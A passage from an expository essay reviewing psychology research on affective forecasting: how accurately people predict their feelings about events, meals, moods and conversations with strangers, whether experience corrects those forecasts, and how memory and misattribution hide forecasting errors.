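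Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, miscoded others, and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reply in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raise the two estimates for questions about the event to 0.53 and 0.50. They dispute the corrections, but add that even with the corrections, the bias is still larger for general feelings after a delay.

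The two sides also disagree about what counts as "immediately". For the rejoinder, Levine and colleagues asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered questions about how well the article was written averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Even a short pause before the rating may therefore make an accurate forecast of someone's first reaction look like an overestimate.

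Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness in general. They disagree about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself. Estimates of that error range from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. For many choices, predicting feelings about the event matters more than predicting general happiness. Levine and colleagues argue that people choose concerts, holidays and dentist visits mainly by how they expect to feel during the experience and when they think about it later. But someone deciding whether to move to a city for its concerts also needs to know how often she will think about them.

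### Forecasts that are too high but in the right order

Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed the raw data of 16 studies, with 1,074 participants, in which the same people forecast their feelings about an event and later reported them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, people did badly on absolute accuracy but better on relative accuracy. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are usually less upset by a positive test than they expected to be. The clinic can still use their forecasts to work out who will take the news worst and prepare those people.

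People's forecasts are still not very accurate. Levine and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.28 in this analysis. If forecasts and feelings both follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one who predicts the stronger reaction will have it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Gosling's example also compares different people's reactions to the same event, whereas someone choosing between two albums has to compare her own reactions to different things. She might know that she is harder to please than her friends without knowing which album she will prefer.

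### Ordinary days

Researchers have mostly studied forecasts about rare events such as elections, and less often daily forecasts. Totterdell and colleagues published a study of daily mood forecasts in 1997, but Levine and colleagues left it out of their meta-analysis because the article didn't report enough information to calculate an effect size.

In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 people in Australia for a week. At the start, participants predicted how they would feel over the whole week. Each evening, they predicted how they would feel the next day, rating four positive emotions, such as "relaxed" and "excited", and four negative ones, such as "sad" and "anxious", from 0 to 100. The next day, they reported how they felt at nine random moments when prompted by phone, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole.

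| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with a rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling tomorrow | 3.3 points too high | 2.1 points too high |
| Negative feeling tomorrow | 5.7 points too high | No clear error |
| Positive feeling next week | 3.3 points too high | No clear error |
| Negative feeling next week | 16.0 points too high | 8.1 points too high |

The errors in the daily forecasts were small for a 100-point scale. Participants overestimated how excited or enthusiastic they would feel, but their predictions of how relaxed and peaceful they would feel were accurate or slightly too low. The weekly forecasts of negative feeling were much less accurate.

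Relative accuracy was more mixed, because forecasts tracked differences between people better than differences between one person's days. When one person's average forecast of positive feelings was 10 points higher than another's, her positive feelings were 8 or 9 points higher. But when a person forecast that tomorrow would be 10 points better than her own average, it was only 2.6 points better on her ratings in the moment and 3.1 points better on her evening rating. For negative feelings, the corresponding day-to-day differences were 2.5 and 2.7 points.

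Together with the published spread of the ratings, these slopes imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between a person's forecasts and her evening ratings of positive feeling. At that correlation, she would correctly predict which of two days would feel better about 60% of the time. She errs partly because she can't know the night before how well she will sleep or what will happen at work, and partly because she doesn't know herself well enough.

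Slopes this shallow matter when someone has to give something up. Suppose a woman expects a party to make her Saturday 20 points better than usual. If the same slope applies to parties, her Saturday will be about 6 points better. She is right to go if she gives up nothing to be there, but she may regret paying for a taxi across town and losing a night's sleep.

In a second study, Moeck and colleagues looked at specific events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 local college students and Stanford alumni named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had actually made them feel. They overestimated negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated positive ones by 0.15, each about 4% of the scale. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, and there was no clear error for sadness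 or disgust.

The participants were also better at distinguishing between unpleasant events than they had been at distinguishing between days in the first study. When someone's forecast of negative feeling was one point above her usual level, her actual feeling was about half a point above it. For positive feeling, the figure was 0.6. Distinguishing between events is closer to what a person needs to do when choosing between activities, although participants in this study only forecast events they expected to dislike. They also knew that morning what the event was, whereas a forecast for a whole day has to cover unplanned events.

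Kaplan, Winslow and colleagues (2020), in *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn't so bad”?*, had 214 workers predict their emotions during 767 work tasks, at least two days ahead. The workers showed no general tendency to expect tasks to be more or less pleasant than they were. For each emotion, about half of the predictions came within half a standard deviation of what the workers later reported.

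### Meals

People have a lot of practice predicting how much they will enjoy their food, so they should be very good at it if practice helps. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people in Germany how much they expected to enjoy their meals over the coming weeks, from 0 to 100. For the next 14 days, participants rated every meal and snack right after eating it, 2,898 in all.

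Participants' forecasts of how much they would enjoy their meals averaged 80, and their actual ratings averaged 81. The averages were this close because individual errors cancelled out, with 30 people expecting too much and 43 too little. The average gap between a person's forecast and her rating of a meal was 15.8 points, ranging from about 3 points for the best forecaster to 41 for the worst. People who said beforehand that they didn't generally enjoy their meals much had the largest errors, 22 points on average, and their enjoyment also varied most from one meal to the next.

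Some of the 15.8-point error is unavoidable, because Villinger and colleagues compared a single forecast with every meal. Meals varied so much that someone who predicted her own average perfectly would still have missed by about 10 points per meal.

Participants did not predict their own averages well either. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that the typical forecast missed the person's two-week average by about 13 points, and that the correlation between forecasts and averages was about 0.3. Guessing the group average of 81 for everyone would have missed by only about 9 points. This supports the crowd view, at least for how much people enjoy their meals in general.

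Participants never forecast a particular meal, though. A woman whose forecast for her meals in general is off by 13 points may still know that she prefers the curry to the fish. Forecasts of how people will rate particular films test that kind of knowledge more directly.

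## Whether repeated experience improves the predictions

The people in Villinger and colleagues' study had each eaten thousands of meals, yet they were poor at forecasting how much they would enjoy their food. Researchers can't tell from one forecast per person whether anyone had learned from experience, because the forecasts may have been even worse ten years earlier. To measure learning, they have to ask for a forecast, let the person experience the event, and then ask for another forecast.

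The learning rule from the concert example gives a way to score the result. If *f* is a forecast and *r* is how the event felt, the share of the error that someone corrects is

*α* = (new *f* − old *f*) / (*r* − old *f*)

A concert-goer who expects to rate a concert 9, rates it 5.5 and then expects to rate the next one 8.3 has an *α* of 0.2. If her *α* were 0, she would ignore the first concert, and if it were 1, she would expect the next to be the same. Both extremes are usually mistakes, because one concert is some evidence about the next but not conclusive.

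Correcting the level of a forecast improves absolute accuracy but need not improve relative accuracy. Research on learning has mostly looked at the level.

### Experience without better forecasts

People who fail a driving test often take it again, so some candidates already know what failing is like. Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007), in *Affective forecasting: Why can't people predict their emotions?*, asked candidates how they would feel if they failed. Those who did fail got over it sooner than they had forecast. Candidates with more experience of failing made forecasts that were no more accurate than anyone else's.

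A strength of the study is that the test mattered to the people taking it. But the study compares different people. Someone on her fourth attempt has spent more on lessons than a first-time candidate, and a fourth failure may be worse for her than a first. She could have learned a good deal about how she reacts to failing once and still be facing a new situation.

The candidates also had to predict how long their disappointment would last, which is hard to learn from experience. An examiner tells a candidate that she has failed, but to learn that she recovers in three days, she would have to notice for herself when she stopped minding.

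Ayton and colleagues found another obstacle to learning from experience. A week after the test, candidates who had failed rated their chances of passing lower than they had just before it, and the change was related to how disappointed they had been at first. Suppose a candidate gives herself a 70% chance just before the test, and a week after failing says it was about 50%. The lower estimate makes the failure easier to live with, but it also hides the fact that she coped with an unexpected failure, so she has less reason to expect to cope with the next one.

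Experimenters can avoid the problem of comparing different people by randomly assigning who receives good or bad news. Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert (2001), in *Lessons from the Past*, gave people positive or negative feedback on a test. Neither group felt as happy or as unhappy as people had predicted. Only those who had received negative feedback then made more moderate predictions about their reactions to future feedback, but this may be because they had decided that the test was no good.

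If so, their forecasts improved for the wrong reason. They learned that one test was worthless rather than that they get over bad news quickly, a lesson that would also apply to exams, job interviews and driving tests. Someone who has learned only that one test was worthless will make the old mistake again when she fails a test she respects.

People who learn that a prediction was wrong may not apply the lesson to similar experiences. Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, studied the belief that a treat tastes better straight after something worse. In four experiments, people expected this contrast even when they did not experience it. Shortly afterwards they remembered correctly that there had been no contrast, but after a longer delay they recalled having felt one. Getting people to concentrate on their enjoyment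 removed the false memory. But those who had learned that the contrast did not occur with jellybeans still expected it with ice cream.

It isn't obvious that people should have generalized between jellybeans and ice cream. The two foods differ in several ways, and a cautious person might want to try both. But someone who treats every food as a new case, as the concert-goer may treat every band, never gathers much evidence about contrast in general.

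### Forecasts that move part of the way

In *Learning from Experience*, Ricardo describes a recent experiment at the University of New Hampshire in which 208 undergraduates solved anagrams that the researchers presented as a measure of intelligence. Beforehand, each student predicted how strongly they would feel thirteen emotions if they did better than most of their peers, and if they did worse. After the first round, the researchers gave the students invented scores, telling a random 102 that they had outperformed 97% of their peers and the other 106 that they had outperformed only 26%. The students immediately rated their feelings, then made a second set of predictions before another round of anagrams.

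The students had overestimated their reactions, especially to good news. They lowered their second forecasts, again more after good news. But in the group that received good news, the second forecasts were still closer to the first ones than to what the students had just felt. In the other group, the second forecasts were not reliably closer to either. In *Learning from Feelings*, a poster on the same data, Petagna and Wormwood report that across the whole sample, second forecasts were closer to the first ones than to what the students had felt.

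The published summary is slightly inconsistent about the size of this pull towards the old forecast. Ricardo gives a standardised effect of 0.14 after good news and 0.40 after bad news, but the test statistics printed beside them imply a larger effect after good news. The two figures have probably been swapped, since the text also describes a stronger pull after good news.

Ricardo illustrates the pattern with a student who expects her happiness to be a 6, feels a 3, and next time predicts a 5. Her *α* is one-third. It is tempting to call this a failure to learn, because she has moved only one point when she was wrong by three. But how far should she have moved? The ideal correction depends on how unsure she was and how much her reactions vary:

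*k* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of her uncertainty about her usual reaction, and *R* is the variance of her reactions around it from one occasion to the next. If the standard deviations are 1 point and 1.4 points, *k* is about 1/(1 + 2), or one-third, and she would have corrected her forecast by the right amount.

If every later success felt like a 3 and she kept correcting a third of the gap, her forecasts would approach 3 fairly soon, running 5, 4.3, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.4. An experiment with a single round of feedback can't distinguish her from someone whose forecast drops to 5 and stays there.

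The students may still have corrected too little, because their first forecasts were too high on average. If the forecasts had been merely uncertain, about as many would have been too low as too high. A student who knew that her classmates' forecasts tended to be too high would be right to make a larger correction, but from her own feelings alone she could easily conclude that she was having an off day.

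The experiment had no group that made both forecasts without receiving feedback, so part of the change might come from answering the same questions twice. Students also had reason to doubt the feedback. According to Petagna and Wormwood, some of the anagrams had no solution, so students who scored badly could reasonably blame the test, as people may have done in the 2001 study. Students told that they had beaten 97% of their peers might not have quite believed it after spending several minutes on an anagram like ADSHK.

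In both experiments, people found it harder to correct their expectations of good news, but the results differ on whether one pleasant experience changes those expectations at all. The New Hampshire students who reported more anxiety or depression updated less accurately, but the relationships were weak, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.16.

### Too much weight on the present

People can also fail to learn by correcting their forecasts too much. *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process* (Takano and Ehring, 2023) compared people's forecasts of their own moods with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next mood, compares the prediction with the mood the person reports, and corrects its next prediction by a share of the error. That share, called the "Kalman gain", is the *k* in the formula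 above. The filter sets it based on estimates of how noisy and how changeable the person's moods are.

In its simplest form, the filter begins each step with an uncertainty *P* about the person's underlying mood. A new rating reduces this to (1 − *k*)*P*. Before the next step, the filter adds some uncertainty back because the mood may have drifted. If moods never drifted, *k* would fall towards zero as ratings accumulated, and the forecast would settle at the person's average. But *k* stays high when moods drift quickly, because old ratings soon go out of date.

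Takano and Ehring ran three studies in which members of the public repeatedly rated how they felt and forecast how they would feel later:

| Participants | How far ahead they forecast | Their errors compared with the filter's |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2–3 hours | Larger (standardised difference 0.42) |
| 87 | 1–2 hours | Larger (0.30) |
| 91 | 1 minute | No clear difference in size (0.17), but more optimistic |

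If the differences follow a bell curve, the filter was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participants in the first study and about 62% in the second, so a sizable minority did as well or better.

The participants' main mistake was to assume that they would go on feeling the way they felt at that moment. In terms of the filter, their *k* was too close to one. Suppose a woman's happiness varies at random around an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The more her forecast depends on how she feels now, the worse it gets:

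| Weight on her current feeling | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (she always predicts 60) | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 (she predicts her current feeling) | 21.2 |

The last row also shows why practice does not help her. Each forecast equals her current feeling and ignores everything she felt before, so her thousandth forecast is no better than her first. Real moods persist for a while, so current feelings should get more weight than they do in this example, particularly in a forecast one minute ahead. That may be why people predicted almost as well as the filter over a minute but less well over hours.

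DFG's *Computational modeling of pessimistic future views in individuals with depressive symptoms* (2023), a final report from Germany's main research funder, describes the same habit in people watching emotional film clips, who expected their feelings to stay as they were for the next few minutes even though the clips kept changing. The researchers conclude that this habit prevents people from learning from their errors, because they hardly consider their earlier forecasts when making new ones. Many would also misremember those forecasts if they tried to recall them.

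In the same project, people reported their feelings ten times a day for a week and named the activities they were most and least looking forward to. Those with more depressive symptoms underestimated how much a pleasant activity would improve their mood, and this error predicted their symptoms six months later. They had plenty of chances to notice that a walk or a visit had cheered them up, but such chances don't seem to change what people expect.

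Some of the tendency to project the present may come from the procedure, however. Participants rated their current feelings immediately before predicting their future ones, so the first answer could have influenced the second. Boerendonk (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Modelling Affective Forecasts*, notes that Takano and Ehring raise this problem themselves. The researchers also collected little information about what participants knew was coming. Someone with a dentist's appointment that afternoon has good reason to predict feelings that differ from her average, but the filter had no data on such events.

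Liepelt's *Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences* (2025), another bachelor's thesis, is a partial replication with 30 Amsterdam students. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the students and the filter over three and six hours. This does little to settle the question, because when Boerendonk applied the filter to data from the same project, it missed negative feelings by 34 points on average, while a model that predicted each feeling from the previous one missed by 11. A gap that large suggests a problem with the filter's setup more than it shows how well people know themselves.

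Still, the original result is the first evidence so far that software with a record of someone's past can predict their feelings better than they can. That record consisted of feelings the person had typed in several times a day. A filter given only their clicks or purchases would have had no errors in their forecasts of feelings to correct.

Larger samples suggest that people do improve with repetition. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect* (2025) reanalyzed data from 4,607 people and ran four new experiments on 1,806 Americans. It found signs of learning, as the gap between the feelings people expected and those they later reported shrank. The learning depended on introspection and was unrelated to people's social choices. Someone could therefore get better at predicting her feelings without choosing differently, and a system that records only choices would not detect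 the improvement.

The gap between predicted and reported feelings can also shrink without forecasts improving. Feelings may become milder as a task grows familiar, or people may report the feeling they had predicted. The measure is most convincing when other people can observe the outcome.

### A week of talking to strangers

The clearest case of learning concerns conversations with strangers, which most people dread more than they need to. *Why do people avoid talking to strangers?* (Sandstrom and Boothby, 2020) combined seven studies with 2,304 participants. In most of the studies, people rated their worries about a conversation beforehand and then reported how it had gone. They enjoyed the conversation more than they had expected to, by about one standard deviation.

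The students were too pessimistic in both settings, but by very different amounts. Among 78 students who talked for five minutes to someone working for the researchers, the average fell from 3.3 before the conversation to 1.9 after it. Among 198 students who approached strangers of their own choosing every day for a week, it fell only from 2.95 to 2.62. A researcher's assistant is presumably pleasant to talk to, and may not be representative of strangers in general.

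Sandstrom and Boothby also cite experiments on trains and buses in Chicago, where commuters enjoyed talking to fellow passengers more than they expected and were almost never rejected. Commuters have a lot of experience sitting next to strangers but lack experience talking to them, which more years of silent commuting would not provide.

Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022), in *Talking to strangers*, gave people repeated experience by turning conversations into a game. Manis (2022) describes the study in *Psychology researchers find that a simple “talking to strangers” intervention is surprisingly effective*. The researchers recruited 286 people at one American and one British university and gave them a scavenger hunt on their phones. Over five days, participants could complete up to 29 tasks, each requiring them to find somebody who fitted a description, such as a person drinking coffee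 or wearing interesting shoes. One group had to talk to the person they found, while the control group only had to observe them.

Compared with the controls, the people who talked became less pessimistic about being rejected and more optimistic about their conversational ability. Both gains lasted at least a week after the study. In daily reports, their expectations became more positive and more accurate day by day. Sandstrom and colleagues note that earlier attempts to persuade people that their fears were overblown had failed.

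Manis reports that the control group also improved somewhat on the same measures, although Free-Range Kids, a site about children's independence, describes the group's pessimism as unchanged. If Manis is right, simply comparing forecasts from before and after the week would have overstated the effect of the conversations. Looking at strangers, playing the game or answering the questionnaire every day may each have helped a little.

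The two gains were also in predicting a stranger's behavior (whether they will talk to you) and your own skill (whether you can keep a conversation going), not how much you will enjoy yourself. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can unlearn a fear of rejection, but weaker evidence that they can learn what they like.

Rejection is unusually easy to learn about because each attempt ends in a clear yes or no. Free-Range Kids reports an expected success rate of 40% with the first stranger and an actual rate of 92%. Suppose a student expects 40%, and five people in a row agree to talk to her in one day. That would happen on about one day in a hundred if the true rate were 40%, but on about two days in three if it were 92%, so one such day should be enough to make her doubt her forecast.

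In practice, beliefs changed slowly. A student can always tell herself that she approached only friendly-looking people, and she may be partly right, because she chose them. That explanation is harder to maintain over a week. One participant in *Nervous about talking to strangers?* (Sandstrom, 2023) recalls, "I was never turned down by anyone." A week without rejections is easier to sum up than a week of slightly better moods.

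### Why this case was different

Three features of the experiment probably helped. The researchers told people to have the conversations, so those who expected the worst could not avoid them. The answer came within seconds and was hard to misread. The next task was nearly identical to the last, so there was little doubt that the lesson applied.

The less successful cases lack at least one of these, or had too little repetition:

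| Study | Did researchers assign the experience? | Was the outcome quick and clear? | Was the next task the same? | What happened to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving tests | No | No, disappointment fades gradually | Yes | No better with experience |
| Test feedback, 2001 | Yes | Quick, but people could dismiss the test | Similar | More moderate only after bad news |
| Jellybeans | Yes | Quick, but easy to misremember later | No, ice cream | No carry-over |
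| Anagrams | Yes | Quick, but open to doubt | Yes, once | Moved part of the way |
| Daily moods | No | Fairly quick, but noisy | Yes, many times | Stayed close to the current mood |
| Strangers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for five days | Better than the controls' |

The six studies differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. The daily mood results are the hardest to fit to a simple rule about when experience improves predictions. People forecast their feelings repeatedly, answered the same question each time, and learned the outcome within hours, yet they still relied too heavily on how they felt when they made the forecast. However, their outcomes were harder to interpret than a stranger turning away. Someone who expected a mood of 65 and reported 55 might have forecast badly, slept badly, or used the scale a little differently that day.

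*Product Experience Is Seductive* (Hoch, 2002) argues that consumers learn less from trying a product than they believe. They trust experience more than advertising because it is vivid and memorable and doesn't seem intended to sell them anything. But much of it is ambiguous, and they don't notice. Someone who enjoys her first cup from an expensive new coffee machine may well feel she has learned that it pleases her more than her old one. She has only learned that the cup was good, since the old machine might have pleased her just as much that morning.

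Improvement probably also depends on the size and pattern of the original error. Participants in the strangers experiment were wrong in the same direction about nearly everybody, so they could improve by raising all their predictions. A uniform adjustment wouldn't correct the errors of someone who expects too much of some albums and too little of others. She has to learn which features of an album go with which mistake, from outcomes that her mood also affects. None of these experiments tested whether practice makes people better at this, which they would need to choose well among similar options.

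*The Hedonic Expectancy Gap*, a recent paper about why people put off healthy habits, is more pessimistic. It argues that these errors often persist because experience does not reliably correct expectations, and that biased expectations can predict later behaviour more strongly than the feelings people actually had. The driving tests and the jellybeans fit this view, but it is too pessimistic about strangers, because a few days of assigned practice changed expectations that years of ordinary life had not changed.

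The concert-goer falls in the middle. Nobody has to send her to concerts, and she knows by the end of the evening whether she enjoyed herself. But the band changes every month, she can always blame a poor view or a late train, and she never gets feedback as clear as a refusal. If she wrote down her predicted nine before each concert and her actual score on the way home, she would have a record of thirty-six errors, nearly all in the same direction, which would be about as hard to explain away as a week of strangers saying yes.

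## How memory and misattribution hide the errors

The concert-goer would need a written record because she may not remember expecting a nine. To learn from a disappointing concert, she has to know what she expected, how the evening felt and what made it disappointing. People make mistakes about all three, and each mistake can hide the error in the forecast.

### Misremembering the forecast

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) ran five studies for *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* and found that people misremember their forecasts as closer to what they later felt. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, students predicted how happy they would be in general five days after the game if their team lost. The Philadelphia Eagles lost, and the 19 Eagles fans who cared about the game were happier than they had predicted. They also remembered their predictions as less gloomy than they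 had been.

Another study followed 73 supporters of John McCain through the 2008 presidential election. It asked how happy they would be about the result, not how happy they would be in general, so the error can't come from the ambiguity of "in general". A week after Barack Obama won, they were less unhappy than they had predicted, and they too remembered milder forecasts. The table adds the jellybean tasters from the fifth study, and its last column follows from the other figures:

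| Event | Forecast | What people felt | Forecast as they recalled it | Share of the error hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl defeat (scale of 1–7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 55% |
| Obama's victory (scale of 1–9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 65% |
| Jellybeans (effect of eating order) | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 89% |

Meyvis and colleagues think that people start from how they feel now when they try to recall how they expected to feel. To test this, they played music to 52 students in June 2008, shortly after Obama beat Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination. The students tried to recall how happy they had predicted in February that they would be in June if Obama won. Those listening to Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* recalled an average prediction of 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to a sombre movement by Mahler recalled 5.54. The difference was only just statistically significant.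 The study shows that mood changes what people recall, but it can't show which group recalled more accurately, because nobody had recorded the students' predictions in February.

The fourth study tested whether these false memories interfere with learning. Forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without it. They expected the purchase to make a large difference, but the 11 who bought it were about as happy as the 29 who didn't. The students later remembered predicting a difference only about half as large as the one they had actually predicted.

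The students had also rated how much purchases in general affect their happiness, on a seven-point scale. Those who remembered their forecasts more accurately lowered this rating by 0.71 points over the semester. The others lowered it by 0.27, which could easily be chance. This fits the idea that people who forget their mistakes don't learn from them, but people who remember their forecasts better may also differ in other ways.

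The fifth study is stronger because the researchers randomly chose who would see their old forecasts. They recruited 53 students and again tested the belief that a treat tastes better after something worse. Each student ranked eight jellybean flavours, then predicted how much they would enjoy their middle-ranked flavour straight after their favourite and straight after their least favourite. Within a month, they returned and ate the jellybeans in both orders. They made every rating by marking a line in pencil, and the researchers measured the marks' positions in millimetres.

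Most students expected the middling flavour to taste better after the bad one, though 38% expected the reverse. Either way, the order mattered much less than they expected. Students who got no reminder had predicted a difference of about 30 points, felt one of about 10, and recalled predicting about 12, so they remembered their predictions as nearly right.

The other 22 students found their original answers on top of their papers. The researchers said the sheet was to keep each person's materials together, and didn't ask about it. Everyone then made the same kind of prediction about ice cream. The students who had seen their old predictions predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had for jellybeans, while the others predicted one only 11.9 points smaller.

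The gap between those two figures overstates how much the reminder helped. The published averages imply that the reminded students happened to start with higher forecasts, at about 41 points, so their forecasts had more room to drop, and unusually high forecasts tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. Their forecasts ended near 9 points, compared with about 18 for the other students. This means the reminded students corrected a share of their error, *α*, of roughly 0.94, compared with 0.61 for the others. Both values of *α* may be too high, because no group made ice cream forecasts without eating jellybeans first, and the students may always have expected order to matter less with ice cream.

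It may seem odd that a false memory of being right would do any harm. If someone wrongly remembers predicting 12, why doesn't she predict 12 next time? Meyvis and colleagues argue that people make each new forecast from the same general intuition, and revise that intuition only when they notice that it has failed. The old forecast enters the learning rule twice, as the starting point and as the thing to compare with experience, and on this account only the comparison changes:

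new *f* = old *f* + *α* (*r* − recalled *f*)

Suppose the concert-goer's memory hides 89% of her error, as the jellybean tasters' did. After a concert that felt like a 5.5, she remembers having expected about a 5.9. If she lowers her forecast by a fifth of the gap she remembers, her next forecast is 8.9, rather than the 8.3 it would be with an accurate memory. After thirty-six concerts she would still expect about a 7.1. So this kind of forgetting would greatly slow her learning, but it can't fully explain why she still expects a 9.

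If she used the 5.9 as her next forecast, she would be nearly right straight away. Meyvis and colleagues suggest that this may happen when the next experience is identical to the last, and that the false memory would then help. They think people more often face related but different experiences. For a new band, she would probably go back to her general idea of what concerts are like.

Meyvis and colleagues doubt that people misremember their forecasts because they want to think of themselves as good forecasters, partly since the students in the purchase study also misremembered their forecasts for the outcome that hadn't happened. Wishes may matter more when people recall how likely an event seemed. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden's win*, reports that this kind of false memory was stronger among Republicans, whose candidate lost in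 2020.

### Misremembering the experience

People can also miss a forecasting error because they remember the experience as closer to their forecast than it was. According to Meyvis and colleagues, *How Happy Was I, Anyway?* (Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert, 2003) found that supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore overestimated how much the 2000 presidential election would affect their general happiness, and later remembered feeling much as they had predicted. A Macmillan textbook reports that four months after learning the result, Bush's supporters overestimated how happy they had been and Gore's underestimated it.

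Memory moved towards the forecast in that study and away from it in the studies by Meyvis and colleagues. The length of the delay may explain the difference. A week after an election, people can still consult their feelings about it. After four months the feelings have faded, and people may have to rely on their beliefs about how elections affect them. The earlier jellybean experiments fit this explanation, since the false memories of contrast appeared only after a longer delay.

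Misremembering the experience causes a more lasting error than misremembering the forecast. If the concert-goer remembers her 5.5s as 8s, the learning rule lowers her forecast to 8 and keeps it there, however many concerts she attends.

Holidays provide some of the best evidence. *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) reports three studies in which people expected an event to be better than they found it at the time, and remembered it as better within days. One study followed cyclists on a three-week tour of California, who complained along the way about rain, exhaustion and dull companions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 5% of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, and 61% said during the trip that they were. As early as a week afterwards, only 11% remembered being disappointed.

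Some of this may not be forgetting. A cyclist who is soaked and miserable on the fourth day can truthfully say that she is disappointed, and later truthfully say that the trip as a whole was not a disappointment. But the cyclists would have needed to remember the wet days to forecast the next tour better.

Looking forward to an event may make the memory of it more positive. MindBlog's *An optimistic outlook creates rosy past* (2018) describes research in which people imagined events going well or badly, then took a memory test on narratives about those events. After imagining an event going well, people were more willing to say that a pleasant detail had been in the narrative and less willing to say that an unpleasant one had. Imagining it going badly had no such effect. If the same is true of real evenings, the concert-goer's happy anticipation would keep her from correcting her forecasts,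 while dreading a party would not distort someone's memory in this way.

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) studied whether people decide to repeat an experience based on how they predicted it would feel, how it felt at the time, or how they remember it. Two weeks before leaving on holiday, 41 students predicted how much they would enjoy it. During the holiday, they reported how they felt when a handheld computer beeped, seven times a day. Four weeks after returning, they recalled how much they had enjoyed the trip, and about a week later they said whether they would take it again.

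The students remembered more pleasant feelings than they had reported on holiday, and also more unpleasant ones. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the uneventful stretches in between. *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of postdecisional affect* notes that focalism, one cause of exaggerated forecasts, also affects judgments of past feelings.

Only remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether students wanted to repeat the trip. Their enjoyment at the time mattered because it shaped the memory, but where the two differed, their wishes followed the memory. There was some evidence that expectations also affected memories, beyond what happened on the trip. With 41 students, the study could have missed a modest direct effect of enjoyment at the time. Students also looked back on the whole trip both when rating their memory of it and when saying whether they would repeat it,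 which may have made those answers agree more closely.

Laboratory work by Kahneman and others supports this. Wirtz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put a hand in ice water twice. They were more willing to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful than the one they had rated less painful at the time. Such memories depend mostly on the most intense moment and the last one, and little on how long the experience lasted. A superb encore could therefore greatly improve how people remember a concert that dragged for two hours.

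Memories of feelings are still more accurate than forecasts of them. For *Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2020) asked 957 people how happy, angry and scared they would feel if Donald Trump won the 2016 election. They asked people how they felt just after he won, and three weeks after the election asked them to recall those feelings. People remembered their feelings more accurately than they had predicted them, but believed their predictions were more accurate. Predictions seemed more vivid, apparently because the election mattered more to people before it happened. The concert-goer might likewise remember a dull evening fairly accurately and still put more trust in her prediction of the next one.

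### Crediting the wrong cause

Even if she remembers both her forecast and the evening correctly, she still has to decide what to infer about the next one. *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (Haggag, Pope and colleagues, 2019) studies a common mistake in this kind of inference. Someone who tries a restaurant when she is very hungry may later think the food was excellent, when it was ordinary and tasted good because she was hungry.

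In their experiment, people drank either three cups of water or half a cup, then mixed themselves a new drink from milk, orange juice and sugar. The thirstier people enjoyed it more, which is no mistake. Haggag said on a Charles Schwab podcast that the researchers contacted everyone again a few days later and asked how likely they were to make the drink in future. Those who had been thirstier the first time said they were more likely to make it. Haggag and colleagues give evidence against several alternative explanations, such as that these people were imagining future occasions when they would be thirsty again.

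In data from thousands of amusement park visitors, those who had pleasant weather on their latest trip were more likely to say they would return and to do so.

Olssen and Rafey (2020) set out a simple model of the mistake in *Projection Bias and Attribution Bias*, their teaching notes for an economics course at MIT. Write *u*(now) for how much someone would enjoy a thing in present conditions, and *u*(then) for how much she would enjoy it in the conditions in which she last had it. Her forecast is a mixture of the two:

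forecast = (1 − *γ*) × *u*(now) + *γ* × *u*(then)

A *γ* of 0 means she allows fully for the change in conditions, and a *γ* of 1 means she ignores it. Suppose the concert-goer would rate a band 8 outdoors on a warm June evening and 5 in a cold hall in January. She last saw them in June, and her *γ* is one-half. She forecasts 6.5 for the January concert, so she prefers it to a film at home that she would rate 6, even though she would enjoy the film more. She would make the same mistake with any *γ* above one-third.

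After the January concert, she correctly forecasts 6.5 for another January concert, because the conditions are the same. But she also forecasts 6.5 for next June, which is too low. Her experience corrects the error only while conditions stay the same, and when they change, it produces a new error in the other direction.

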